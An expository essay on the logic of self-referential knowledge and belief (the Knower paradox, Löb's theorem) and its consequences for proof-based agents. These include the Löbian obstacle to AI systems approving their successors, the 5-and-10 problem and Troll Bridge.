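An agent that reasons about itself needs beliefs about its own beliefs. *Logical Theories for Agent Introspection* (Bolander 2003) describes a robot that has stored the positions of a black, a white and a dotted block. Someone adds a striped block and asks the robot to put it on the dotted one. The robot should ask where the striped block is, but first it has to notice that it doesn't know. This conclusion is about the robot's stored sentences if we model belief with sentences, and about which states the robot can rule out if we model belief with sets of possible states. The two models lead to different notations for "the agent knows that A", and logicians disagree about which notation an agent needs and which is safe.

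### Predicates and operators

In the first notation, "knows" is a predicate, like "is even", and K(⌜A⌝) applies it to the name of the sentence A, such as its code number. In the second, "knows" is an operator, like "not", and goes directly in front of the sentence, as in KA. The operator suits models that use sets of states, because we can count KA as true when A is true in every state the agent considers possible.

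An operator is enough for many beliefs about oneself. The robot can represent "I know that I don't know that the striped block is on the white block" by using K twice. It can also generalise over blocks, and represent that for every block x, it doesn't know whether the striped block is on x. But with an operator it can't represent "I know nothing about the striped block", because this generalises over what the robot knows. Kx would be ungrammatical, since an operator needs a sentence and x stands for an object. If K is a predicate instead, the robot can deny that there is any x such that x is about the striped block and K(x). Bolander's other examples include "some of my beliefs are false" and "Alice knows at least as much about skiing as I do".

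Perlis (1988), in *Languages with Self-Reference II*, mentions another advantage of the predicate. Suppose Bill and Kathy share a telephone number, and John knows Bill's number but doesn't know that Kathy's is the same. Logic normally lets us replace a term with another term for the same thing. If we do this within the scope of a belief operator, "John believes that Bill's number is 277-1265" becomes "John believes that Bill's number is Kathy's number", which is false. Operator logics therefore need special rules to block the replacement. The predicate doesn't need them because it applies to the name of a whole sentence, and the terms in the sentence are not replaceable parts of its name.

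These advantages don't prove that beliefs about oneself have to be about sentences. Bolander's argument concerns first-order languages, where variables stand only for objects. If we also allow variables that stand for propositions, we can treat belief as an operator and still write "for some p, I believe p and not p". So the robot needs some way to generalise over everything it believes, but it could generalise over propositions instead of sentences.

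Generalising in this way can produce self-reference. Suppose a woman believes that some of her beliefs are false. This is one of her beliefs, so it is partly about itself. If all her other beliefs are true, it is true if and only if it is false. In practice, at least one of her other beliefs is almost certainly false, which makes this one true and avoids the contradiction. More generally, Bolander (2005) notes in *Self-reference and Logic* that if a language can refer to all its own sentences, any sentence about everything the language can refer to is also about itself.

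A predicate also lets us construct self-referential sentences deliberately. We can use the diagonal lemma or, without any coding, a description that fits only the sentence containing it. For example, someone might write on an otherwise empty blackboard, "The robot does not know any sentence on this blackboard."

### The Knower paradox

Suppose Mr X reads the sentence "Mr X does not know this sentence." If he knew it, it would be true, because nobody can know something false. But then he would not know it. So he doesn't know it, and the sentence is therefore true. Mr X can follow this argument too, so he seems to know the sentence after all. Bolander traces this paradox, called the Knower, to a 1960 paper by David Kaplan and Richard Montague.

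In 1963 Montague turned the reasoning into a theorem about formal theories. Consider a theory that contains PA and has a predicate K for what some agent knows. Two principles about K seem reasonable:

- **The truth principle.** For every sentence A, the theory proves K(⌜A⌝) → A. Whatever the agent knows is true.
- **The proof rule.** If the theory proves A, it also proves K(⌜A⌝). The agent knows whatever the theory proves.

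Any theory that satisfies both is inconsistent. By the diagonal lemma there is a sentence D that is provably equivalent to "the agent does not know D", and the theory proves each of these lines:

1. D ↔ ¬K(⌜D⌝). This is the diagonal lemma.
2. K(⌜D⌝) → D. This is the truth principle.
3. K(⌜D⌝) → ¬K(⌜D⌝). From lines 1 and 2, if the agent knows D, it does not know D.
4. ¬K(⌜D⌝). This follows from line 3.
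5. D. This follows from lines 1 and 4.
6. K(⌜D⌝). This is the proof rule, applied to line 5. It contradicts line 4.

The derivation assumes less about the agent than Löb's theorem assumes about provability. It doesn't require the agent to combine its beliefs by modus ponens, or to know that it knows something. The proof rule does imply that the agent knows every theorem, which no real agent does, so someone who models belief as stored sentences could reject the rule. But the derivation applies the rule only once, to a sentence D that has a five-line proof. If the agent can follow five lines, a limit on the length of its reasoning would not explain why it fails to know D.

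Another response is to accept that someone can prove a sentence without knowing it. Mr Y, or anyone else except Mr X, can know that Mr X does not know the sentence. On this view, Mr X may have a true belief with an excellent justification that still isn't knowledge. Halbach and Horsten (2021), in *Self-Referential Gettier Sentences*, treat knowledge and belief as predicates and use self-referential sentences to construct such cases as counterexamples to the definition of knowledge as justified true belief.

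### The same problem for belief

Beliefs can be false, so the truth principle does not apply to them. In 1980 Richmond Thomason showed that a similar problem arises if an agent merely believes that its beliefs are true. Suppose that an agent believes the axioms of arithmetic and that its beliefs meet four conditions, for all sentences A and C:

- It believes every truth of logic.
- If it believes A and "if A then C", it believes C.
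- If it believes A, it believes that it believes A.
- It believes "if I believe A, then A is true".

Such an agent believes every sentence. Now let D be a sentence equivalent to "the agent does not believe D". The agent can prove this equivalence from arithmetic, so it believes it. By the last condition, it also believes "if I believe D, then D". From these two beliefs it concludes "if I believe D, then I do not believe D", and therefore "I do not believe D". By the equivalence, it then believes D. By the third condition, it believes "I believe D", which contradicts its belief "I do not believe D", and every sentence follows from a contradiction.

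Montague's two principles lead to a contradiction in the theory that describes the agent, whereas Thomason's conditions make the agent's own beliefs inconsistent but can leave an outsider's description of the agent consistent.

Perlis proves a related limit on how well an agent can recognise what it does not believe. Suppose an agent's beliefs form a theory with enough arithmetic to contain a sentence D that is equivalent to "I do not believe D". Suppose also that if the agent believes a sentence A, it believes "I believe A", and if it doesn't believe A, it believes "I do not believe A". If this agent believes D, it believes both "I believe D" and "I do not believe D". If it doesn't believe D, it believes "I do not believe D", which is equivalent to D, so it believes D after all. The agent is therefore inconsistent. This result rules out a consistent robot that recognises every gap in its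 beliefs, but it does not prevent the robot from noticing that it has no information about the striped block.

### Do operators avoid the paradox?

Many logicians took Montague's theorem as a reason to write knowledge as an operator. The best-known logic of this kind, S5, contains operator versions of the truth principle and the proof rule, and two further axioms. One is that the agent knows C if it knows A and "if A then C". The other is that if the agent doesn't know something, it knows that it doesn't.

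We can check that S5 is consistent by deleting every K from it. The truth principle KA → A becomes A → A. The axiom about ignorance, ¬KA → K¬KA, becomes ¬A → ¬A. The remaining axioms also become truths of logic, and the rules derive only truths of logic from truths of logic, so no proof in S5 ends in a contradiction. The Knower does not arise in S5 because S5 does not prove the equivalence D ↔ ¬KD for any D. Deleting the K would turn that equivalence into D ↔ ¬D, a contradiction.

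Perlis argues that operators look safe only because the languages that use them can't describe their own sentences. People routinely talk about sentences of their own language. For example, we might tell someone that we would have understood her if she had said "John" instead of "Mr Smith". To express this, a language must be able to describe the result of replacing one expression in a sentence with another, and to assert the resulting sentence.

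Perlis first adds an operator Sub, where Sub(P, Q, A) is equivalent to P with every occurrence of A except the last replaced by Q. Take any sentence P, and let R be ¬Sub(P, P, P). Then Sub(R, R, P) is equivalent to R with its first two P's replaced by R, which is ¬Sub(R, R, P). Since Sub(R, R, P) is equivalent to its own negation, the logic is inconsistent. But the argument doesn't involve knowledge, so it shows only that no consistent logic can include this substitution operator.

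Perlis's other result bears more directly on knowledge. He adds a predicate "true" to S5, with restrictions that keep it consistent in an ordinary first-order language. Roughly, "A is true" is equivalent to A unless A contains "not true", which needs special treatment. Putting the knowledge operator in front of "x is true", where x is a variable, gives "the agent knows that x is true", so the operator and the truth predicate can together serve as a knowledge predicate. Perlis then constructs a sentence equivalent to "the agent does not know that this sentence is true". The restrictions don't block it, because its "not" applies to "know" and not directly to "true". Montague's derivation therefore applies, and S5 with this truth predicate is inconsistent.

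Two years before Perlis's paper, des Rivières and Levesque (1986), in *The Consistency of Syntactical Treatments of Knowledge*, had approached Montague's theorem from the opposite direction, by limiting the predicate. They reasoned that if operators are safe because they can express less, a predicate limited in the same way should be safe too. So they keep the predicate but apply the principles about knowledge only to sentences translated from the operator language. In these sentences, K applies only to the quoted name of another such sentence, never to a variable.

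This is consistent, because we can interpret "the agent knows A" as true when A is a true translated sentence, and as false otherwise. Both of Montague's principles then hold for every translated sentence. The Knower sentence D is still in the language, but it isn't a translated sentence, because it applies K to a code number that it describes by a calculation. Under this interpretation, D is true and the agent does not know it, without contradiction.

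Perlis objects that such a restriction needs a better justification than avoiding inconsistency. If knowledge implies truth because of what knowledge is, this should hold for every sentence an agent can know, including "some of my beliefs are false", which the restriction excludes. He instead separates the two principles, applying the proof rule to belief, which he interprets as provability, and the truth principle to knowledge, which he defines as true belief. The resulting theory is consistent. It proves that the agent knows "the cat is on the mat or it is not". For the sentence D that is equivalent to "the agent does not believe D", it proves that the agent believes "D or not D" but not that the agent knows it.

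Perlis showed that an operator becomes inconsistent when the language can describe its own sentences, and des Rivières and Levesque showed that a predicate becomes consistent when the principles no longer cover such descriptions. The choice between predicate and operator therefore matters less than what the language can express and which sentences the principles cover.

### Does common knowledge bring in the paradox?

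Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, argues that the standard operator logics are unsuitable for people. People can think about self-referential sentences, so he holds that a logic of human knowledge or belief must include Löb sentences. A Löb sentence L is equivalent to "if the agent believes L, then A", for some sentence A. This is the diagonal sentence from the proof of Löb's theorem, with belief in place of provability.

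He shows that S5 and KD45, the standard logic of belief, both become inconsistent once we add these sentences. KD45 assumes that the agent never believes a contradiction, but not that its beliefs are true. It also assumes that the agent believes the logic's theorems and their consequences, and always knows what it does and doesn't believe. These assumptions include the three conditions for Löb's theorem. "The agent does not believe 0=1" is a theorem of KD45, so the agent believes it. The argument that derives Gödel's second theorem from Löb's then shows that the agent believes 0=1, which KD45 rules out.

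The argument is valid, but it depends on adding Löb sentences to logics that don't contain them. Ahrenbach replies that users of these logics often add self-reference themselves when they add common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge between Ann and Bob if both know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end. Let C be the sentence "A is common knowledge". Then

C ↔ (A and Ann knows C and Bob knows C).

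This equation is self-referential, because C appears on both sides, but it is harmless. In *Self-reference and Logic*, Bolander explains that self-reference leads to paradox only if it involves negation or something equivalent. The equation for common knowledge contains no negation. A Löb sentence contains an equivalent, because L appears in the "if" part of a conditional, and "if the agent believes L, then A" means the same as "the agent does not believe L, or A".

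This difference affects whether we can find a set of states that satisfies each equation. For common knowledge, we start with all the states where A is true. We then remove every state in which Ann or Bob thinks a state outside the set is possible, and repeat until no more states can be removed. Shrinking the set cannot make it easier to know that the actual state is in it, so we never have to put a state back. The remaining set satisfies the equation.

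The same procedure fails for a Löb sentence. When we remove states from L, the agent believes L in fewer states, so the conditional "if the agent believes L, then A" becomes true in more states, and we may have to put some back. If A is "0=1" and the agent's beliefs are all true, as in S5, no set of states satisfies the equation for L. The two equations also differ if we delete their operators. The equation for common knowledge becomes "C if and only if A and C and C", which holds if C is equivalent to A. The Löb equation becomes "L if and only if (if L then A)", which can hold only if A is true. Adding common knowledge to S5 therefore doesn't add Löb sentences.

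Ahrenbach's other argument, that people can think about self-referential sentences, still stands, but his proposed repair does not accommodate such sentences. His two logics block the proof of Löb's theorem by dropping the assumption that agents always know what they know or believe, but they keep the truth principle and the proof rule for knowledge. Montague's derivation needs only those two principles and the sentence D, which is equivalent to a Löb sentence in which A is "0=1". Both logics therefore become inconsistent when we add the sentences they were meant to accommodate.

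### Ann's beliefs about Bob's beliefs

Game theorists usually model beliefs with sets of states, so their models contain no sentences to which a diagonal lemma could apply. But the players still have beliefs about each other, and therefore indirectly about themselves. When Alice predicts Bob's strategy, she has to consider how Bob will predict hers.

Adam Brandenburger and H. Jerome Keisler showed in *An Impossibility Theorem on Beliefs in Games* (2006) that this is enough to produce a paradox. A player assumes something, in their terminology, if it is the strongest thing the player believes, so that it implies all the player's other beliefs. They consider this description:

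Ann believes that Bob assumes that Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong.

Suppose Ann believes that Bob assumes that she believes his assumption is wrong. If she does believe it is wrong, then, as she sees it, Bob's assumption is right, so she doesn't believe that it is wrong. If she doesn't believe it is wrong, then, as she sees it, his assumption is wrong, so she does believe that it is wrong. Both cases lead to a contradiction, so Ann and Bob cannot have these beliefs.

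The formal version uses only states and sets. Each of Ann's states determines which of Bob's states she considers possible, always at least one, and the same is true with the players reversed. A player believes a set if it contains every state the player considers possible, and assumes the set if it contains exactly those states.

Let W be the set of Ann's states in which she believes that Bob's assumption is wrong. A state x belongs to W if Bob's assumption excludes x in every state of his that Ann considers possible in x. Suppose that in some state x Ann believes that Bob assumes W. Then his assumption is W in every state of his that she considers possible, so she believes that his assumption is wrong if and only if x is outside W. But by the definition of W, she believes this if and only if x is in W. This is a contradiction, so Ann has no state in which she believes that Bob assumes W.

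A modeller might want a complete model, which contains every possible assumption each player could make about the other, so that no conclusion depends on having left some belief out. Brandenburger and Keisler proved that no such model exists if the possible assumptions include every non-empty set of states that a first-order language for the model can define. The theorem excludes the trivial case where each player has only one possible belief. If the model has a state where Bob assumes W, it has no state where Ann assumes that Bob assumes W. They interpret this to mean that players who can use the same language as the analyst can think about some statements that they cannot assume.

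The model avoids the contradiction by leaving out a combination of beliefs, much as S5 avoids the Knower by leaving out a sentence, so the theorem doesn't make anyone's beliefs inconsistent. Brandenburger and Keisler also show that complete models exist for a more limited language without negation. That language can't define W, because the definition needs negation to say that Bob's assumption is wrong.

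## Can an agent that is a theory trust itself and weigh its options?

An agent that acts over a long period has to decide whether to rely on future conclusions, either its own or those of a machine it builds. It also has to compare several actions although it will perform only one. If the agent's beliefs form a theory and it acts on what it proves, Löb's theorem makes both tasks difficult.

### Handing over to a successor

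Suppose a controller program operates the gates of a reservoir that must never overflow. The controller relies on a consistent theory T that contains PA. Its model of the reservoir is also a program, so "opening gate 3 is safe" is a sentence of arithmetic, and the controller opens the gate only if T proves that sentence. It can now install a faster machine that would take over the job with the same goal, theory and rule.

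Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, looked for agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, which approve similar agents in turn, so that the design repeats like tiles on a floor. They showed that the most straightforward design fails, and called the difficulty the Löbian obstacle.

Before the controller installs the successor, it has to prove that the installation is safe. It doesn't know which gates the successor will open, and working that out in advance would remove most of the reason for installing a faster machine. Its proof therefore has to be general. Let s be the sentence "opening gate 3 is safe".

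1. If the successor opens gate 3, then T proves s. The controller can verify this from the successor's code.
2. If T proves s, then s is true.
3. So if the successor opens gate 3, opening it is safe.

The controller needs the same argument for every other gate. But line 2 is □s → s, and by Löb's theorem T proves this only if T proves s. The controller can therefore complete the argument only for gates that T already proves safe.

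The result is strangest when T proves that opening gate 3 would cause a flood. T then proves ¬s, which makes line 2 equivalent to "T does not prove s". An inconsistent theory proves everything, so if T proved this it would prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second theorem rules out. So the controller knows that opening gate 3 would cause a flood and that the successor opens only gates it has proved safe, but it cannot prove that the successor will leave gate 3 shut.

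Limiting the length of the successor's proofs doesn't help much. For any given limit, such as a million characters, PA can prove that if s has a proof within the limit, then s is true, but it does so by going through all the proofs of that length. The controller would then have done the successor's work before handing over. A single proof that covered every limit would amount to a proof of □s → s, and by Löb's theorem PA can prove that only if it can prove s.

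The argument also applies when the successor is the same machine at a later time. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted an agent to reason about its own future in the same way as it reasons about the rest of its environment. A controller that reasons this way about whether it is safe to leave itself running tomorrow needs line 2 to cover its own proofs.

### Seven successors and no more

One way around the obstacle is to give the successor a weaker theory. Let T₀ be PA, and let T₁ be T₀ plus the axiom "if T₀ proves A, then A" for every sentence A. T₂ is T₁ plus the same axioms about T₁, and so on up to T₇. If PA is sound, all these theories are sound, since each step adds only true sentences.

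A controller that uses T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, because line 2 of the argument becomes "if T₆ proves s, then s is true", which is an axiom of T₇. The T₆ machine will build its own successor, with T₅, only after proving in T₆ that this is safe. The same axiom covers that proof, so the first controller doesn't need a separate argument about later generations. The chain continues through T₄, T₃, T₂ and T₁ to a seventh successor, which uses PA. No theory in the chain lies below PA, so the seventh successor cannot approve another, and a controller that replaces itself every night reaches this point in a week.

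(The last machine could struggle on by giving up some of PA. For any finite list of PA's axioms, PA proves each sentence of the form "if A follows from this list, then A". But its successors would then have less arithmetic than a textbook.)

Each generation can also prove less than the one before. T₇ proves that T₆ is consistent, but the machine that uses T₆ cannot prove this, however fast its hardware is.

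Starting at a higher level delays the end of the chain of successors but doesn't prevent it. A controller that begins with T₁₀₀₀₀₀₀ gets a million successors. We could also combine all the finite levels into one theory, T_ω, which proves that each Tₙ is sound. A controller with T_ω can choose a successor at any finite level, but that choice limits how many more can follow. Logicians extend the levels beyond ω with larger infinite ordinals, but every descending sequence of ordinals is finite, so the chain still ends.

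### Repairs and what they cost

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways to avoid the obstacle but conceded that these only partly resolve the underlying puzzle about rational agents. One method builds a chain of theories using ZF, the standard axioms of set theory. Hardly anyone doubts that ZF is consistent, though ZF cannot prove it. Each theory Wₙ consists of PA and the claim that, unless the number n codes a proof of a contradiction in ZF, whatever Wₙ₊₁ proves is true. For any particular n, PA can prove that n codes no such proof. So W₀ proves that W₁ is sound, W₁ proves that W₂ is sound, and so on without end.

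The chain is consistent if ZF is. If some number coded a contradiction in ZF, the chain would end at that number with plain PA, and the finitely many theories above it would all be sound. This argument can be formalized in ZF, so ZF proves "if ZF is inconsistent, W₀ is consistent". Suppose W₀ were inconsistent. ZF would prove that W₀ is inconsistent, and therefore that ZF is consistent. By Gödel's second theorem, ZF would then be inconsistent.

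But every theory in the chain proves that ZF is inconsistent. A variant of Gödel's argument shows that a consistent theory in such a chain cannot also prove that the chain goes on forever, so each Wₙ contains the presumably false belief that the chain stops somewhere. This is harmless for the reservoir, because if a consistent theory that contains PA proves that something never happens, then it never happens. Otherwise, PA could verify a counterexample.

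An agent that trusts its successor's theory can fail to achieve a goal that has no deadline. Suppose the goal is that somebody presses a certain button some day. Each agent can press it, or leave it to a successor that acts only after proving that the button will get pressed. Because the agent trusts the successor's theory, it can prove that leaving the button alone achieves the goal. Every successor can reason the same way, so nobody ever presses the button. Yudkowsky called this the procrastination paradox.

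Benja Fallenstein suggested a repair that lets the successor keep exactly the same theory. The language gets a new constant κ, which stands for some unspecified number. For every formula A(x), the theory has the axiom

if κ > 0 and this theory proves A(κ), then A(κ − 1).

If the theory proves that something holds for κ steps, the agent therefore concludes only that it holds for κ − 1. Suppose the controller's rule is to act only on a proof that the reservoir will not overflow in the next κ days. Tomorrow's machine will have a proof that covers κ days from tomorrow. From this the controller can infer only that the reservoir is safe for κ − 1 days from tomorrow, but adding today gives κ days from now, which is what its own rule requires. (If κ is 0, there is nothing to prove.) The controller can therefore approve tomorrow's machine, which can approve its own successor by the same argument.

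We can show by induction that the theory is sound for any value of κ. If κ is 0, the new axioms are vacuously true. If all the theorems are true when κ is n, then the new axioms are true when κ is n + 1, and so are all the theorems. The reservoir is therefore safe for any number of days.

The controller itself cannot prove that κ is greater than 0, so it is no closer to proving "if I prove it, it is true" for a sentence that doesn't mention κ. The method works for goals that the designer can divide into steps and count down, and the designer has to do this beforehand. It also needs a world that the agent can reason about. Soares (2014), in *Tiling agents in causal graphs*, reports that certain proof-based agents can tile in environments where they can prove some basic properties, and shows that causal graphs with a particular structure are such environments.

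An agent can also give up certainty, as logical inductors do when they trust their later prices only approximately. Demski (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credits Stuart Armstrong with observing that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Armstrong did not show that such agents approve successors like themselves, but Demski sketches some basic results of that kind for agents that maximise expected utility.

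### Is there an obstacle at all?

Morgan Rogers argues in *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* that these repairs address a question nobody should have asked, since people rely on their own reasoning every day without proving that it is sound. The post led to a long exchange with Abram Demski.

Rogers points out that the symbols of a logic have no meaning of their own. An agent needs a map from its formulas to things in its environment, and its reasoning is sound if what it proves is true under that map. No logic can guarantee this. For example, a chess program that lacks the rule for castling will draw false conclusions about some positions, and Löb's theorem isn't needed to explain why. Rogers thinks the obstacle is Hume's problem of induction in another form, since Hume had already observed that pure logic cannot justify our expectations about the world.

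So every agent that acts on its reasoning has to assume that the reasoning is sound, and this assumption, which Rogers calls a metalogical belief, lies outside the logic. An agent with this belief can trust any proof in its own logic, even one found by another machine, so it could delegate the search for proofs to a faster machine. Rogers warns that adding the belief to the logic as an axiom would make the logic inconsistent, by Löb's theorem.

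Demski replied that this depends on which belief we add. Let L be the agent's logic. Adding "L is sound" to L is harmless and gives a stronger logic L′, which is sound if L is. Adding "L is sound, and so is this very belief" leads to a contradiction. But the harmless version doesn't solve the problem, because an agent that reasons in L′ trusts agents that use L but not agents that use L′, so it doesn't trust itself. In terms of the reservoir, it has moved from T₀ to T₁.

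Rogers answered that as long as the successor produces valid proofs in L, the controller needn't care about the successor's other beliefs, which could even be inconsistent. Rogers also insisted that the metalogical belief leaves the agent's reasoning unchanged and matters only when the agent applies a finished proof to the world.

This puzzled Demski more than anything else in the post. He and Rogers both accepted Löb's theorem and the proofs in the 2013 paper, which are about agents of a specified design. If the new agent reasons as the old one did, the same proofs apply to it, and it still won't install the successor. Demski repeatedly asked what the agent with the extra belief does differently, and complained that Rogers seemed to treat the belief as a talisman in the agent's back pocket.

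### What an agent's design assumes and what the agent endorses

To find common ground, Demski borrowed the word "alief". He used it for the axioms and theorems that inform an agent's actions, and "belief" for those the agent would explicitly endorse. Someone who can ride a bicycle but can't explain how it stays upright has the first kind of knowledge without the second. The controller alieves T because it opens gates based on T's proofs, but it doesn't believe T because it can't endorse the general claim that what T proves is true. The obstacle, according to Demski, is that a purely logical agent cannot believe its own aliefs and can trust another agent only if it believes that agent's aliefs.

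Rogers liked the distinction but rejected this condition for trust. Rogers thought that a definition under which no agent trusts itself must be a bad one, and that it should be enough for one agent to alieve what the other believes. Demski took trust to mean being willing to leave an important task to someone, and the agents in the 2013 paper are not willing to do that. He later wrote that he had been too stubborn about this definition, and that the paper says only that Löb's theorem seems, naively, to present an obstacle.

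The two definitions suit different ways of delegating. The controller can ask a faster machine for a proof that opening gate 3 is safe, check the proof line by line and open the gate itself. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this, because T proves s once someone has supplied a proof of s. As Demski pointed out, the theorem only prevents the controller from trusting proofs it hasn't seen. Rogers is right that delegating the search needs no proof of soundness, and checking a proof is usually much quicker than finding one. But the reservoir needed a machine that could replace the controller, and a machine that has to wait for the controller to check every proof can't do that.

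We could turn Rogers's belief into something the agent does by giving the controller a second rule, to install any machine for which T proves "this machine acts only on T's proofs or on this second rule". The controller would then install the successor, the successor could install another, and if T is sound, every gate any of them opens is safe. This would answer Demski's question about behaviour. T is unchanged and still does not prove its own soundness, so the controller's earlier failure to hand over came from the rule that every action needs a proof that it is safe.

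The second rule also has drawbacks. It is guaranteed to be safe only from the standpoint of the designer, who believes that T is sound, and the controller cannot evaluate the rule or improve on it. The rule also ties every later generation to T and rejects a machine that reasons equally well in a way the designer did not foresee. Barasz and colleagues encountered a milder form of this problem with CliqueBot, which cooperates only with exact copies of itself.

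Changing the model of belief helps less. If we model the controller's beliefs as sets of states, and all the truths of arithmetic hold in each state, then the controller knows that PA is consistent and can approve a successor that relies on PA. But it also knows which gates are safe, because facts about gate safety are truths of arithmetic, so it has no use for a successor's proofs. Dropping closure does not help much either. Löb's argument is only twelve lines long, and an agent that stores the sentence "whatever I prove is true" avoids inconsistency only as long as it doesn't work through the argument.

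### The five and the ten

The second difficulty arises even without a successor. Suppose an agent can take either a $5 note or a $10 note, and it wants as much money as possible. Its program searches the proofs in PA, up to some length, for a proof of a sentence of the form "if I take the 5, I get x dollars, and if I take the 10, I get y dollars", where x is greater than y. If the program finds one, the agent takes the 5. Otherwise it takes the 10. As in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agent knows its own code and the code of the world, which pays out the note that the agent takes.

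Let P be the sentence "if I take the 5, I get 5 dollars, and if I take the 10, I get 0 dollars".

1. Suppose that PA proves P.
2. Then the agent finds the proof. Since 5 is greater than 0, it takes the 5.
3. It gets 5 dollars, so the first half of P is true.
4. It does not take the 10, so the second half is true as well. In logic, a conditional is true whenever its "if" part is false.
5. So if PA proves P, then P is true. PA can follow lines 1 to 4 from the code, which means that it proves □P → P.
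6. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P.
7. The agent finds the proof and takes the 5.

P resembles the belief of Smullyan's patient, whose treatment will work if she believes it will. In both cases, accepting the sentence makes it true.

The argument ignores the limit on the length of the search, but Critch's bounded version of the theorem accounts for it. If the limit is high enough, the agent finds a proof of P and takes the 5. An agent whose limit is too low finds no proof and takes the 10, so more reasoning leads to a worse choice here.

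PA has not proved anything false. "If I take the 10, I get 0 dollars" is true because the agent does not take the 10, just as "if 97 is even, I get 0 dollars" is true because 97 is odd. But the agent wanted to know what it would get if it took the 10, and a sound theory can prove conditionals like these without providing that information.

The proof-based agent that cooperates with its copy in the Prisoner's Dilemma does better, because it records every payoff it can prove and picks the action with the highest one. PA has a short proof of "if I take the 10, I get 10 dollars", which follows directly from the world's code. A proof that taking the 10 pays nothing would only add a lower entry to the record. If PA proved "if I take the 5, I get 100 dollars" and this were the highest entry, the agent would take the 5 and get 5 dollars, so PA would have proved something false. If PA is sound, the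 agent therefore always receives the highest payoff on its record. Here that is at least 10 dollars, so it takes the 10.

Keeping the record protects the agent only when the agent can prove the good action's payoff. It doesn't help if that payoff depends on something PA cannot prove, such as PA's own consistency.

### Doing what one has proved one will not do

The better-known remedy is a rule that the agent applies before anything else. If the agent finds a proof that it will not perform some action, it performs that action immediately. People who work on these agents call this "playing chicken with the universe".

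With this rule in place, a consistent PA never proves "I will not take the 10", so the agent never acts on the rule, perverse as it sounds. Suppose PA did prove it. The agent would find the proof and take the 10. PA can prove what a program does by tracing its run step by step, so it would also prove "I will take the 10", and would be inconsistent.

This blocks the argument for the 5. PA proves "if I take the 10, I get 10 dollars" from the code of the world. If it also proved P, the agent would have a proof of "I will not take the 10", since nobody can get both 10 dollars and 0 dollars, and would therefore take the 10. So □P no longer implies P, and Löb's theorem can't be used to prove P.

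An agent with a limited search must look further for proofs about what it won't do than for proofs about payoffs. A proof of "I will not take the 10" that uses P is slightly longer than the proof of P, so an agent that looks equally far for both might find P and narrowly miss the longer proof.

The rule also requires the agent to be ready to do anything on its list, including things it ought never to do. If one option is to burn both notes, the agent must burn them if it proves that it won't. This is safe as long as the theory is consistent, which the agent can't prove. If a designer has added an axiom that contradicts the others, every sentence becomes provable, and the agent will take whichever action it checks first.

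An agent that cannot predict its own actions can miss out on cooperation with others. Suppose an agent follows the rule, with no limit on its search, and plays the Prisoner's Dilemma against FairBot, which cooperates only if PA proves that its opponent does. If PA proved that the agent cooperates, it would also prove that the agent does not defect, and by the rule the agent would defect. So if PA is consistent, it does not prove that the agent cooperates, and FairBot defects. An opponent that relied on a stronger theory, such as PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent, might be able to predict the agent.

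In Troll Bridge, an agent follows the rule and still goes wrong because of Löb's theorem. Demski wrote up the example and credits its results to Sam Eisenstat. The agent can cross a bridge, which is worth 10, or stay put, which is worth 0. If the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent, a troll will destroy the bridge and the agent will get −10. Since PA is presumably consistent, the agent ought to cross. The agent applies the rule first and then picks the action with the highest payoff it has proved. Let Q be the sentence "if I cross, I get −10".

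1. Suppose that PA proves Q, and that the agent crosses anyway.
2. PA proves that staying pays 0, so Q counts against crossing. The agent could have crossed only because it also proved a better payoff for crossing, or because the rule told it to.
3. A better payoff would contradict Q unless the agent does not cross. So in both cases PA proves "I will not cross".
4. But the agent did cross, and PA can verify this, so PA is inconsistent.
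5. The troll therefore destroys the bridge, and the agent gets −10.

Lines 1 to 5 show that if PA proves Q, then Q is true. PA can prove this too, so by Löb's theorem PA proves Q, and the agent doesn't cross even though the bridge is safe. The rule stops PA from proving that the agent won't cross, but PA can still prove that crossing would be a disaster, because if this agent crossed after such a proof, that would be a sign that PA is inconsistent. Keeping a record of payoffs doesn't help either, because a consistent PA cannot prove that crossing yields 10.

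### What the agent with the five got wrong

Two agents with the same language and theory behave differently when choosing between the notes. One stops at the first proof that favours the 5 and loses money, while the other compares everything it has proved and loses nothing. The failure therefore comes from the rule that turns proofs into an action, in particular from its use of "if I do this, I get that" to estimate what the action is worth.

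The agent can go wrong even if its beliefs aren't closed under deduction. It needs to find only one proof in PA that is short compared with its search limit. An agent with a very limited set of inference rules would avoid this problem, but it would also miss the proofs that let two copies cooperate.

The failure can also occur when beliefs aren't modelled as sentences, although Löb's argument uses a sentence to produce it. Suppose we model the agent's beliefs as a set of possible states, and the agent is certain that it will take the 5. It takes the 10 in none of those states, so it believes "if I take the 10, I get 0 dollars" and every other conditional that starts the same way. A similar problem arises with probabilities. The probability of getting 10 dollars, given that the agent takes the 10, is the probability of both together divided by the probability of taking the 10, which is zero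 if the agent is certain that it won't take the 10, so the division is undefined.

Savage's theory of choice avoids the gap because it assigns each act a consequence in every state, whether or not anyone performs the act. The modeller specifies what taking the 10 would pay, and the agent only has to look it up. A proof-based agent has to work this out from a description of the world that includes its own program, and it might be able to prove from that description what it will choose.

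## Would an agent that says only true things produce a theory?

An agent whose beliefs form a theory loses self-trust, so it matters whether the agent has a good reason for its beliefs to form one. One possible reason is that whatever follows from true sentences is also true, so an agent that wants to state as many truths as it can should state every consequence of what it has already stated. Paul Christiano disputed this in a 2011 blog post, "Confronting Incompleteness", and defended the post on the forum LessWrong, in the comments on *Some thoughts on AI, Philosophy, and Safety*, where he had announced his blog.

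### The printing game

In Christiano's game, a program prints sentences about the natural numbers, which can include sentences about programs. It should print as many true sentences as possible and no false ones.

No program can achieve a perfect score, and MIT OpenCourseWare's *Gödel’s Theorem* even gives this as one version of the first incompleteness theorem.

Smullyan made the same point without arithmetic, using an imaginary printing machine. *World's shortest explanation of Gödel's theorem* (2009) retells his argument. The machine prints strings of symbols, some of which are statements about the machine. For any string x, the statement NPR\*x means that the machine will never print xx, which is x written twice in a row. When x is NPR\*, the statement becomes NPR\*NPR\*, which means that the machine will never print NPR\*NPR\*. If the machine printed this statement, the statement would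 be false. A machine that prints only true statements therefore never prints it, so the statement is true.

One commenter used similar reasoning against Christiano's game. If a program A prints only truths, then "A does not print this sentence" is true, and A does not print it. A second program could print that sentence along with everything A prints, so every program can be beaten. The commenter asked whether Christiano knew of any strategy better than printing all the consequences of some formal system.

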